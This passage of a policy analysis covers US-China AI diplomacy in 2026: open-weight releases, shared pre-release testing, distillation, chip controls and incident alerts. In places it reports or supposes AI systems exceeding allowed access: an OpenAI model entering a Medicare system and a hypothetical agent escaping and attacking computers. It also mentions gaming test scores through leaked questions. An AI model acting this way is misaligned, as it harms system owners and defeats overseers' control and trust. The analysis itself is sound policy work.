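The last benefit is less concentration of power. If only three companies had frontier models, they could decide who may use them, at what price and for what. A published model gives their customers an alternative, even if few of them use it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives the example of tools built around a model. A closed provider will build only so many, such as Anthropic's programming product Claude Code, but anyone can build and sell tools for an open model.

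Publishing K3's weights spreads power less widely than the word "open" suggests. Few organisations can afford to train a model of this size, and the licence gives Moonshot control over most commercial hosting. Still, Moonshot cannot take K3 away from a company that has already downloaded it for its own use, and neither government can do so remotely.

### What each government wants from open models

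K3's release set off an argument in Washington. On 21 July, Bessent told Fox Business that the administration "supports open-source models" but not the theft of intellectual property. According to MeriTalk, he said the government had found traces of American models in many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions. According to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), the US government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to develop K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that Washington was stigmatising Chinese companies on "groundless pretexts".

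If the accusation is true, keeping weights private protects less than it appears to. A rival can distil a closed model and publish the resulting model's weights, which others can then run without the original developer's filters and account bans. Pressure on Chinese companies over distillation is therefore partly a policy on open models, even when officials present it as a matter of intellectual property.

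American companies lobbied for open models. In an August industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership depended on a strong, open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Americans should embrace Chinese models such as Kimi instead of banning them. Both companies stand to gain from openness, since Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips. According to Mozilla, by September Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

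In its July 2025 plan, the White House responded to Chinese models by encouraging good American ones. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's figures, Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models but is about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so a developer who wants the strongest open model still has reason to choose a Chinese one.

The Chinese government has also been reconsidering the open release of model weights. In July, the consultancy Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how they release weights. Trivium described China as moving to limit the spread of its open models abroad while the United States moved to limit their entry.

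On 16 October China published a draft list of technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. It also covers the design of some advanced AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

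EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls distinguish between handing over technology and giving access to a service. For example, a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model through a website. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

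The exemption protects K3, which was already public, so restricting it would have been pointless. The treatment of future models is less certain. If officials decide that putting a listed model's weights on a foreign website is an export, the developer may need at least a simplified licence first. Beijing would then have a checkpoint just before publication, when safety testing is most useful. So far the draft has not stopped major releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it came out.

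Both governments value open models for the influence and customers they bring, and both want to hold some technology back. They disagree more about which technology to hold back and whose models should spread. That leaves some room for an agreement on how to release open models safely, provided neither government uses it to weaken the other's industry.

### Shared tests before publication

The K3 assessment shows that a government can test a rival country's model before its weights are released. It needed only the days between Moonshot's launch of the service and its release of the weights. A planned arrangement could improve on this by having the developer give testers the weights a few weeks before release, so that they could run their full set of tests on their own machines.

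Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing open-weight models before release than to testing closed ones, because the developer intends to publish the weights soon. If Moonshot or Amazon still objected to sharing them early with foreign testers, each could use testers in its own country, who would follow methods that both governments had agreed on. The other side could repeat the tests once the weights were public. A false report would be discovered within days, much faster than most arms control violations. By then the model could not be recalled, but the laboratory that wrote the report would find it hard to get its next one believed.

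Testers would have to examine the model as the developer intends to publish it, and again after removing its refusals and giving it some further training on dangerous material, since users can do both. AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Deciding what to do about a bad test result is harder. Nobody had announced a score at which Moonshot should have kept K3's weights private, and neither government could easily accept the other's right to set one. Under a less ambitious rule, each government would decide for its own companies and tell the other which tests it had used. This would be weaker than a common limit, but it would at least make publishing an untested model embarrassing.

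American and Chinese experts could start by each testing two models that are already public, K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and comparing their scores. Neither side would need access to a closed model, which has been the most awkward part of any exchange. Any difference in the scores could only come from the testing methods.

### Staged release

K3 had a short staged release, with eleven days of hosted use before the weights were published. A developer could extend the hosted stage to months, then give the weights to approved researchers and defenders before publishing them. During the hosted stage, the developer could still monitor for misuse, fix weaknesses or decide not to publish the weights.

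Delaying the release of weights helps most when defenders can use the time. A software company can repair the flaws that a new model finds, and AISI recommends using the gap between closed and open models for this. The case for delay is weaker for biological weapons, because no one can immunize a population against a new pathogen within three months. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone make such a weapon, the developer should probably withhold the weights, or train a version without the dangerous knowledge before publishing any.

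Staging also has drawbacks. A ministry that wants to run its own model would have to rely on the developer's service in the meantime, which is the dependence it hoped to avoid. The list of approved defenders would raise the same questions of fairness as Anthropic's did with Mythos. A company that waited could also lose users to one that did not, so Moonshot would have little reason to wait alone. A company's own policy cannot fix this, but the two governments could help if both asked their developers to observe the same minimum waiting period for models above an agreed level of ability.

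The waiting period would need to be short. If open models are three months behind closed ones, a compulsory six-month wait would triple the gap, and Beijing would see it as favoring American companies.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The protocol Bessent proposed in May was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That is no longer possible for weights that anyone can download. The governments can still make misuse harder at the points a criminal has to pass through after getting the model.

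One such place is the cloud, where American and Chinese companies could agree on common warning signs, such as a new customer who rents many chips and runs a model against thousands of outside computers. They could close accounts that show these signs and tell the authorities. Officials could also exchange the digital fingerprints of modified models that criminals pass around, so that hosts could recognise the files. Criminals could evade this check by changing the weights slightly, but many would not bother.

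For biological weapons, physical materials are a better checkpoint than the model. A would-be attacker with good instructions from a model still needs equipment and often synthetic DNA. The two governments could ask suppliers to screen orders, which would work equally well whether the instructions came from K3, a closed model or a textbook.

Cyberattacks are a harder subject because each government employs hackers and suspects the other's. A Chinese official who reported a group using K3 against American hospitals might worry about exposing an operation that another ministry had tolerated. The two governments could more easily begin with fraud and ransom attacks by gangs that have no link to either state, since those gangs rob both Chinese and American companies.

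## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 and what is left for Miami

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention such an agreement. The two governments left most details of their September announcement unsettled, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in mid-December.

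### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the meeting, Bessent spoke in New York at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contacts between the two countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. He expected three things from the AI dialogue:

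- an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release;
- an exchange of best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

The first two were new, since the text that the governments agreed in September mentions only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. But Bessent's offer was limited, because comparing testing methods does not oblige anyone to test. He also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

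China did not publicly endorse this list. In their Xinhua report on the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote that Bessent had described a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but they mentioned none of the three items. The omission is weak evidence that Beijing rejected the items, since it had already agreed to one of them, the alert channel.

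Trump's support was also uncertain. On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Bessent nevertheless presented himself as conducting the dialogue at Trump's direction. The two statements are consistent only if comparing tests and sending warnings do not count as governing AI, and the Treasury probably wants Trump to see it that way.

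### One meeting, two accounts

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents talked for about an hour. They also discussed trade, farm purchases and Iran, so they cannot have gone far into AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade.

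In the official Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen coordination, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua kept Trump's term when reporting his remarks and used "AI" when reporting Xi's.

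Trump and Xi sounded further apart in public. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Caixin noted that Xi had also called for deeper cooperation on AI in his speech to APEC business leaders.

Bessent announced the military agreement on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

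| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous major military action | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general | A subject for exchanging best practices | AI must always be under human control |
| Safety measures | "Minimum guardrails", without a definition | Prevent AI's security risks through closer coordination |
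| How the public learned of it | Speech and television interviews | Written readout and state news agency |

The accounts are compatible, since keeping AI always under human control would presumably require humans to be involved in decisions to use force. But Xi's sentence is general enough to apply equally to chatbots or power stations, and it does not commit China's armed forces to any particular practice. After the Beijing summit in May, China publicly confirmed the AI dialogue while the White House stayed silent, whereas this time Washington described an agreement that Beijing had not confirmed.

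Xi may have agreed in conversation without wanting a public commitment, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more precise. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and neither country's defence ministry visibly took part in the announcement. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more weapons than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments officially reported the Lima statement, while the Shenzhen pledge rests on one man's interview.

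Bessent also described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous in major military actions. Later in the interview he spoke only of "no major military operation" starting without a human. The first version might forbid warships from using guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which some carry because a sailor would be too slow. The second would allow this, and would also allow a small drone to choose its own target, provided nobody regarded the attack as a major operation.

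"Involved" is a weak word in both versions. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a software-generated list is involved in each decision, but has 36 seconds to make it.

Russian President Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and the three presidents met on the same day. Sun Chenghao had hoped to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Bessent attributed the new pledge only to Trump and Xi.

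### Where "minimum guardrails" comes from

Some headlines reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC, not from a joint document. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump described a shared strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but said that he and Xi had not gone into a definition. The article converts dollar figures into yen, so it may be translated from a Japanese report, and Trump's English words may have been slightly different.

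On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulations that would control or suppress the technology and would not allow them. He could hold that view and still want a few guardrails, but without a definition, nobody can tell whether the guardrails include anything beyond the incident channel and the military pledge that the two governments had already announced.

Trump had been no more specific about guardrails after the Beijing summit in May.

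### The missing November round

The September announcement set a date for only one commitment, a further exchange in the AI dialogue by November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government had publicly confirmed that an expert round had taken place.

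Officials may have met without announcing it. They may also count the presidents' own conversation as the November exchange, since Bessent had said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Counting that conversation would satisfy the wording, but it would have given technical experts no time to compare their tests. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) shows that China's commerce ministry confirmed the first round, held in New York, within four days. The silence after Shenzhen therefore makes a full round seem unlikely, but does not rule it out.

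Part of the explanation may be that the AI dialogue is attached to the trade talks and has no schedule of its own, so it can easily go without a meeting when the trade officials have other business. The commerce ministry described the New York meeting as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. On 13 November, the trade officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs, by video.

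Postponing the experts' meetings matters because their job was to work out how the incident channel would operate. Until they do, the channel is only an announcement. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm in itself, and governments often miss such dates.

### What the two governments have still not defined

EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after a warning. The Shenzhen meeting did not publicly settle any of these points.

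A case from Australia shows why the governments need a threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

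Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead. No one was hurt, and the data were statistics, so an American official could reasonably decide that the case fell short of Bessent's "national security level". A Chinese official who discovered an American program inside a government computer would probably disagree. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that one side could mistake a technical event like this for an attack. A threshold based only on damage would not prevent that mistake. The governments could add a simpler rule that each must warn the other whenever a model enters the other's systems without permission, however little it does there.

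Bessent spoke of each country warning the other about incidents involving "its" models. That works for closed models but is unclear for open-weight ones. If a gang in Texas uses Kimi K3 to attack a bank in Shanghai, the model is Chinese, the attackers are in the United States, and the model's developer, Moonshot, may know nothing about the attack. Both governments could conclude that the other should have sent the warning. A better rule would require whichever government learns of an incident first to warn the other.

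**Staffing.** Neither government has named the office that will send or receive messages.

The duties that follow a warning could be very modest, such as confirming receipt and keeping the relevant computer logs until both sides agree that the incident is over. But keeping the logs would depend on private companies, which might routinely delete them after a few weeks, so each government would need a way to tell a company to stop deleting them.

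Abiri argues in Caixin that warnings help only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange on pre-release testing would bring them closer to that subject, but Abiri wants them to discuss duties, and pre-release testing remains voluntary in the United States. American officials could begin with CAISI's work on Kimi K3, which is public, unlike the tests under Trump's June order.

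### Can anyone check the military pledge?

Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge would be hard to check even if both sides acted in good faith. Missiles leave a visible trail and inspectors can count launchers, but the wreckage from a drone strike looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. The evidence is in the software, orders and approval records, which armed forces guard closely.

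MacCarthy and Schonander defend the Lima statement on the grounds that each country wanted the restraint anyway, but this argument applies less well to ordinary weapons. A nuclear power has almost nothing to gain by letting a machine decide to launch, whereas a commander whose enemy is jamming the radio link to his drones has a lot to gain by letting them continue without instructions. The two countries would therefore be most tempted to break the pledge during a war, when neither would be likely to admit it.

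Even without inspections, each government could publish the rules its forces follow for approving an attack that AI has recommended, and officers could explain in military talks what "involved" and "major" mean. If an autonomous weapon then fired by mistake, near Taiwan for example, the other side would at least know which rule had been broken and could ask for an explanation. Published rules, unlike an interview on CNBC, would also give each government's own lawyers and officers something to refer to.

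### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six.

To distil a model in this way, a company sends it a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company needs an account, or many accounts, but not the stronger model's weights. Developers commonly use the technique on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and it is not in itself illegal. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using the models' answers to build rival products.

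In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard, but that does not answer the complaint about the terms of use. Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

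The accusation makes shared testing harder. To find out whether a closed model will help with a cyberattack, testers send it thousands of questions, rephrase them and record the answers. In the developer's logs, this can look much like the start of a distillation campaign. An American company whose government has just told it that Chinese firms are copying its models will not want a Chinese institute to query those models in bulk, even if the institute is interested only in safety.

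If test questions leak to a developer, it can also train its model to refuse those specific questions, raising its score without making the model much safer. American officials who already suspect Chinese companies of copying would expect them to do this, and Chinese officials would have grounds to suspect American companies of the same.

Neither problem rules out an exchange of methods. A Chinese institute could describe how it designs a test, CAISI could run a version of it on American models, and each side could keep its actual questions secret. But Chinese testers could not repeat the result on a closed model and would have to trust the American report.

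The two countries also have a technical reason to discuss distillation, which can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. If American testers find that a closed model has a dangerous ability, it would be useful to know which Chinese models might have acquired it. But a Chinese company could hardly supply that information without admitting that it had distilled the model, and companies won't admit this as long as Washington treats every such admission as grounds for sanctions.

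### Chips in other countries' data centres

The second dispute began in the week of the summit. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

Earlier controls dealt mainly with the export of chips to China, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and using them over the internet. The new rule controls who uses a chip as well as where it is. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

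Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had also blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, that Chinese orders were few, and that China's own chipmakers were probably many years behind.

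American officials have tried to keep chips and AI safety apart. They left export controls out of the alert proposal in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended the same. Keeping the subjects apart is difficult when the same minister handles both. In his CNBC interview, Bessent welcomed the limits on remote access and insisted that competition would not affect the military pledge. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip limits as a test of the improved relationship.

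The rule does not directly prevent experts from comparing tests, which takes little computing power, but it may do more damage to the exchange of warnings. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, and an AI agent it is training there escapes and attacks computers in California. The most useful thing Beijing could send Washington would be the servers' addresses. Under the new rule, those addresses might also show that the data centre was supplying a Chinese company without a licence. Beijing would be giving Washington evidence against one of its own companies, and the company might not tell Beijing about the escape at all.

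Aviation has a solution to a similar problem. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. The aviation regulator has promised not to use the reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. The two governments could likewise promise not to use incident warnings to enforce export controls. An American administration would find this hard to promise, because Congress wants stricter enforcement. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 3 December 2026) reported that lawmakers were considering stronger chip controls in the annual defence bill.

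Washington's rule would do even more harm to a shared register of computing power. It gives American officials a reason to find out which data centres Chinese companies rely on, and it gives those companies a reason to conceal them. Chinese officials would have to assume that Washington would use any such list to decide which data centres to cut off next. Beijing's draft controls on AI exports, published in October, create a smaller problem of the same kind, because Chinese testers may want to know whether they need permission to show foreigners how a listed technology works.

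### Does Beijing fear losing control of AI?

Shared testing also depends on whether China's leaders think the dangers are real. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

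Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Chinese officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the party's thinking, so an article meant mainly to influence Americans would more naturally have appeared in English, in a newspaper such as *Global Times*. The essay also fits with other Chinese actions. On 3 November the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

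A sceptic could discount the essay because it has no legal force and its warning is useful to the party. If AI might escape control everywhere, the case for global governance becomes stronger, and Beijing wants to lead that effort through the United Nations and WAICO. Two months earlier, the foreign ministry had accused Amodei of fearmongering for similar warnings. Nothing in the essay would reassure Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat.

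What Beijing allows Chinese companies to do is better evidence of how it sees the danger than either the essay or the foreign ministry's reply. Moonshot was able to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro in the same month as the essay. A government that expected an open model to escape human control within months would probably have stopped the release. Perhaps Beijing considers the danger serious but distant, or thinks today's open models are too weak to cause it. The American government has behaved in much the same way, with less alarming language.

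The essay should therefore make an American negotiator somewhat more confident that China is sincere. China's coming AI legislation will be a better test. If it requires developers to check models for loss of control before release, Chinese experts will have results to compare and a domestic reason to want better methods. If it deals mainly with content and data, as the Cyberspace Administration's existing rules do, the essay will look more like a position paper for international meetings.

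In the autumn of 2026, the Communist Party's leading journal treated AI's risk to human survival more seriously than President Trump, who had dismissed such fears. This does not mean that China would accept stricter checks.

### The agenda for Miami

Trump will host the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December, and he and Xi plan to meet there. Trade is the urgent subject because the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the meeting. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but according to Reuters' account in AsiaOne, that is still to be decided in Miami, as are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction.

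Xiong reported that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Neither side has said whether the plan will include AI. If it does, it would be a natural place to write down what officials have so far described only in speeches and interviews.

The presidents could finish some of the work without a long negotiation. They could put the military pledge into both countries' official statements in the same words. They could also name the office at each end of the incident channel and set a date for technical experts to meet, separately from the trade talks. They could leave thresholds and duties to that meeting, since those need specialists.

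AI may not get much time in Miami. Trump will want results for American farmers after his party's losses in the November midterm elections, and tariffs, unlike AI, have a deadline. New chip controls in the defence bill could also give Beijing a reason to hold back. But an AI statement costs neither side money, so officials who cannot agree on tariffs may welcome one as something to announce. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

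### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and he wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

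He has a good opening on human oversight, since Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen and Bessent's military pledge takes a similar position. Washington and Beijing have agreed to disclose incidents to each other, and a wider agreement would extend this to about twenty governments. Australia would have a strong interest in that after the Medicare breach. But a government that may share the details of an unrepaired software flaw with one rival if it must will be much more reluctant to share them with twenty governments. The wider agreement would probably have to begin with reports of incidents that are already over.

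Independent checks will be the hardest part, because neither superpower has agreed to let outsiders examine its companies' models. G20 declarations normally need every member's consent, so Trump, who has repeatedly said he rejects global rules, could block the whole text. Burnham could offer a voluntary declaration, which Trump might tolerate as he tolerated the channel, or he could go ahead with the willing countries and leave out the two most important ones.

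The compact also has to appeal to countries that care more about access than oversight. Brazil, India and Indonesia are G20 members, but Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Chile are not, and most African countries are represented only through the African Union. "Beneficial use" is the only heading that might cover training, computing power or open models for these countries, and Burnham's office has not yet explained what it would include.

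A British parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks drag on, British legislation may have to wait for them.
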